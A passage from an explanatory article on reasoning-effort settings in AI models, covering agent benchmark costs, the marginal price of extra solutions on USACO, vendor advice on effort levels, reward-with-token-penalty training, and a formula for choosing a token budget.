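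The setup of the agents also affected the scores. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, an agent could take only 20 steps, so a model that checked its work more thoroughly might run out. On three benchmarks, about 40% of failed attempts ran into an obstacle that more reasoning would not remove, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. The software around the model made a particularly large difference on the airline tasks, where o4-mini at high effort scored 18% with one set of tools and instructions and 56% with another, at about half the cost, according to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website.

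The higher reasoning-effort setting cost less in 14 of the 36 comparisons. On AssistantBench, turning on reasoning cut the cost of running Claude 3.7 Sonnet from $56 to $16, while accuracy fell from 16.7% to 13.1%. Users pay for an agent to reread its growing record of the task at every step, so reasoning that leads to fewer steps can save more than it costs. The total cost can also fall because the agent gives up early.

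### The price of one more solution

The average cost of a right answer can hide how expensive the extra ones are. USACO, the leaderboard's programming benchmark, shows the difference. It has 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, and the team has published two sets of results for o4-mini. The last column gives the difference between the settings:

| Source and measure | Low effort | High effort | Difference |
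|---|---|---|---|
| Website: problems solved | 163 (53.1%) | 199 (64.8%) | 36 |
| Website: total cost | $24.60 | $77.28 | $52.68 |
| Website: cost per solution | $0.15 | $0.39 | $1.46 |
| 2025 paper: problems solved | 95 (30.9%) | 178 (58.0%) | 83 |
| 2025 paper: total cost | $21.14 | $44.04 | $22.90 |
| 2025 paper: cost per solution | $0.22 | $0.25 | $0.28 |

In the website's results, low effort solves 163 problems at an average cost of 15 cents each. High effort solves 36 more, but each additional solution costs $1.46, nearly ten times as much, which raises the average to 39 cents. For a user willing to pay 50 cents per solution, low effort is therefore the better choice, even though the average at high effort is below 50 cents.

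The 2025 figures support the opposite choice, because each extra solution cost only 28 cents in those results. The low-effort scores in the two sets of results differ by 22 points, more than the 12 points that high effort added in the website's results. A marginal cost calculated from one pair of runs is therefore a rough estimate.

### What the highest settings add

Wani and colleagues collected results for several models at different effort settings, mostly from Artificial Analysis. The increase in tokens below follows from the efficiency scores they report:

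| Model | Test | Change in effort | Tokens multiplied by about | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | Medium to extra high | 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | Medium to extra high | 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Medium to extra high | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond (science) | High to extra high | 1.7 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond (science) | High to max | 2.7 | −1.7 |
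| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | High to max | 1.6 | +2.4 |

The gains are small, and some of the tests have few questions. GPQA Diamond has 198, so a loss of 1.7 points is about three questions, and the AIME has only 30. The two losses are therefore weak evidence that maximum effort lowers scores. The evidence that maximum effort adds little is stronger, because it agrees with the flattening curve for GPT-6 Astra and with Grayzel's test of proof grading.

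Wani and colleagues measure the efficiency of reasoning by dividing the gain in percentage points by the factor by which tokens increase, and they count anything above 1 as efficient. By this measure, reasoning did best on the AIME and poorly on knowledge questions. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. The measure also ignores the starting number of tokens, so a fivefold increase from 100 tokens, which costs almost nothing, counts the same as one from 20,000, which may cost a dollar.

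Anthropic gives its customers similar advice. In its guide, it recommends starting at high effort for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, because most of the gain comes by that level. Gains above it are uneven, and the maximum setting often adds only a little while costing more and taking longer. Anthropic's warning about overthinking is narrower than people sometimes report. It is part of the advice for an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and applies to some tasks that are less demanding or need a fixed output format. Anthropic gives no figures, but it earns money from every token, so its advice against buying too many is more credible than advice to buy more would be.

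Anthropic warns that when Claude Haiku 5.5 works at low effort as an agent with long instructions, it is more likely to skip a search, omit a check or stop early.

Effort settings are not consistent across models. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 use medium effort by default, while most Claude models use high. Anthropic also changed how much Claude Sonnet reasons at each level between versions 5 and 5.5. The top setting may not produce a longer reasoning trace. According to Raschka, GPT-5.6's "Ultra" setting uses about as much effort as "Max" but divides the work among four agents.

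### How a model learns to follow an effort setting

An effort setting is an instruction that the model has learned to follow. Anthropic calls it a "behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and explains that it changes the prompt the model receives. The setting affects everything the model writes, including its tool calls, although on some models it hardly changes the length of the visible answer.

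Companies disclose little about how they train these settings, but the basic idea can be simple. A developer can put the effort level in the prompt during reinforcement learning and subtract a charge for each token from the reward:

reward = 1 if the answer is right (otherwise 0) − charge per token × number of tokens

The penalty per token is higher when the prompt asks for low effort. Suppose it is 0.10 per 1,000 tokens at low effort and 0.02 at high effort, and that 4,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the chance of a right answer from 50% to 80%. The reasoning adds 0.30 to the expected reward. The total penalty is 0.08 at high effort, so training favours reasoning, but 0.40 at low effort, so training favours a direct answer. On an easy question, where 1,000 tokens would raise the chance only from 98% to 99%, a direct answer earns more reward at both levels.

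A model trained this way adjusts how much it reasons to each question, and the effort setting only changes how readily it reasons. Anthropic calls its version adaptive thinking. At low effort, Claude may skip reasoning on simple problems but still reasons on hard ones. Users cannot turn off adaptive thinking on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

In Moon's preliminary tests, Sonnet 5 at low effort answered two problems from the 2025 AIME with about 10 output tokens each, too few for any reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam. Moon suspects that the model had memorized the answers to the older problems.

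This approach has a weakness because the model must judge a question's difficulty before working on it. In Frederick's experiment, people who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong thought it was easier than those who got it right. A model that relies on how easy a question looks could likewise skip reasoning on trick questions, where reasoning is most needed. When researchers asked Qwen3 judges whether a comparison needed reasoning, the judges almost always answered yes, which is the opposite mistake.

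### When to stop paying for more

A user should pay for more reasoning as long as the expected gain is greater than the price. Let *V* be how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, *p*(*t*) the chance of a right answer after *t* tokens, and *c* the price per token. Writing *k* more tokens is worth it if

*V* × [*p*(*t* + *k*) − *p*(*t*)] > *c* × *k*

Since *V* includes the damage a wrong answer would do, high stakes justify more reasoning, but only if the extra tokens improve the answer. The calculation should also count the wait as well as the price of the tokens.

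The rule gives a definite budget if accuracy follows a straight line on a logarithmic axis, *p*(*t*) = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *t*. The net value, *V* × *p*(*t*) − *c* × *t*, is then highest at

*t* = *Vb* / (*c* ln 10) ≈ 0.43 *Vb*/*c*

Suppose each tenfold increase in tokens adds 20 percentage points to accuracy (*b* = 0.2) and a million tokens cost $10. The best budget is then about 870 tokens if a right answer is worth 10 cents, and about 8,700 if it is worth $1.

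The best budget multiplied by the price is 0.43 *Vb*, so the amount the user should spend does not depend on the price. In the example, it is about 9 cents on each $1 question. If the price falls by 80%, as o3's did, the user should buy five times as many tokens, which keeps the bill the same and raises accuracy by about 14 points. This helps explain why cheaper tokens need not lower bills. The result no longer holds once accuracy approaches its ceiling, because further tokens then add almost nothing.

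The rule can also fail when it looks only one small step ahead. In a long shell game, a model that has followed half of the swaps may be no more likely to name the right cup than at the start. A user who stopped because the last 100 tokens brought no improvement would cut off a trace that was about to reach the right answer. It is safer to compare the current budget with several larger ones, some of them much larger.

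For many judgements, such as those in Chen and Wang's trading study, users cannot apply the rule exactly, because they cannot measure the gain. Where users can check answers, Wani and colleagues recommend starting at medium or high effort on a sample of their own tasks and raising it only if the next level brings enough improvement. The sample may have to be large. If changing the effort level changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions, the measured difference in accuracy on *n* questions has a standard error of about √(0.1/*n*). On 100 questions that is 3.2 percentage points, too large to detect a typical gain from the highest settings. A user would need about 1,000 questions to detect a 2-point gain with reasonable confidence.
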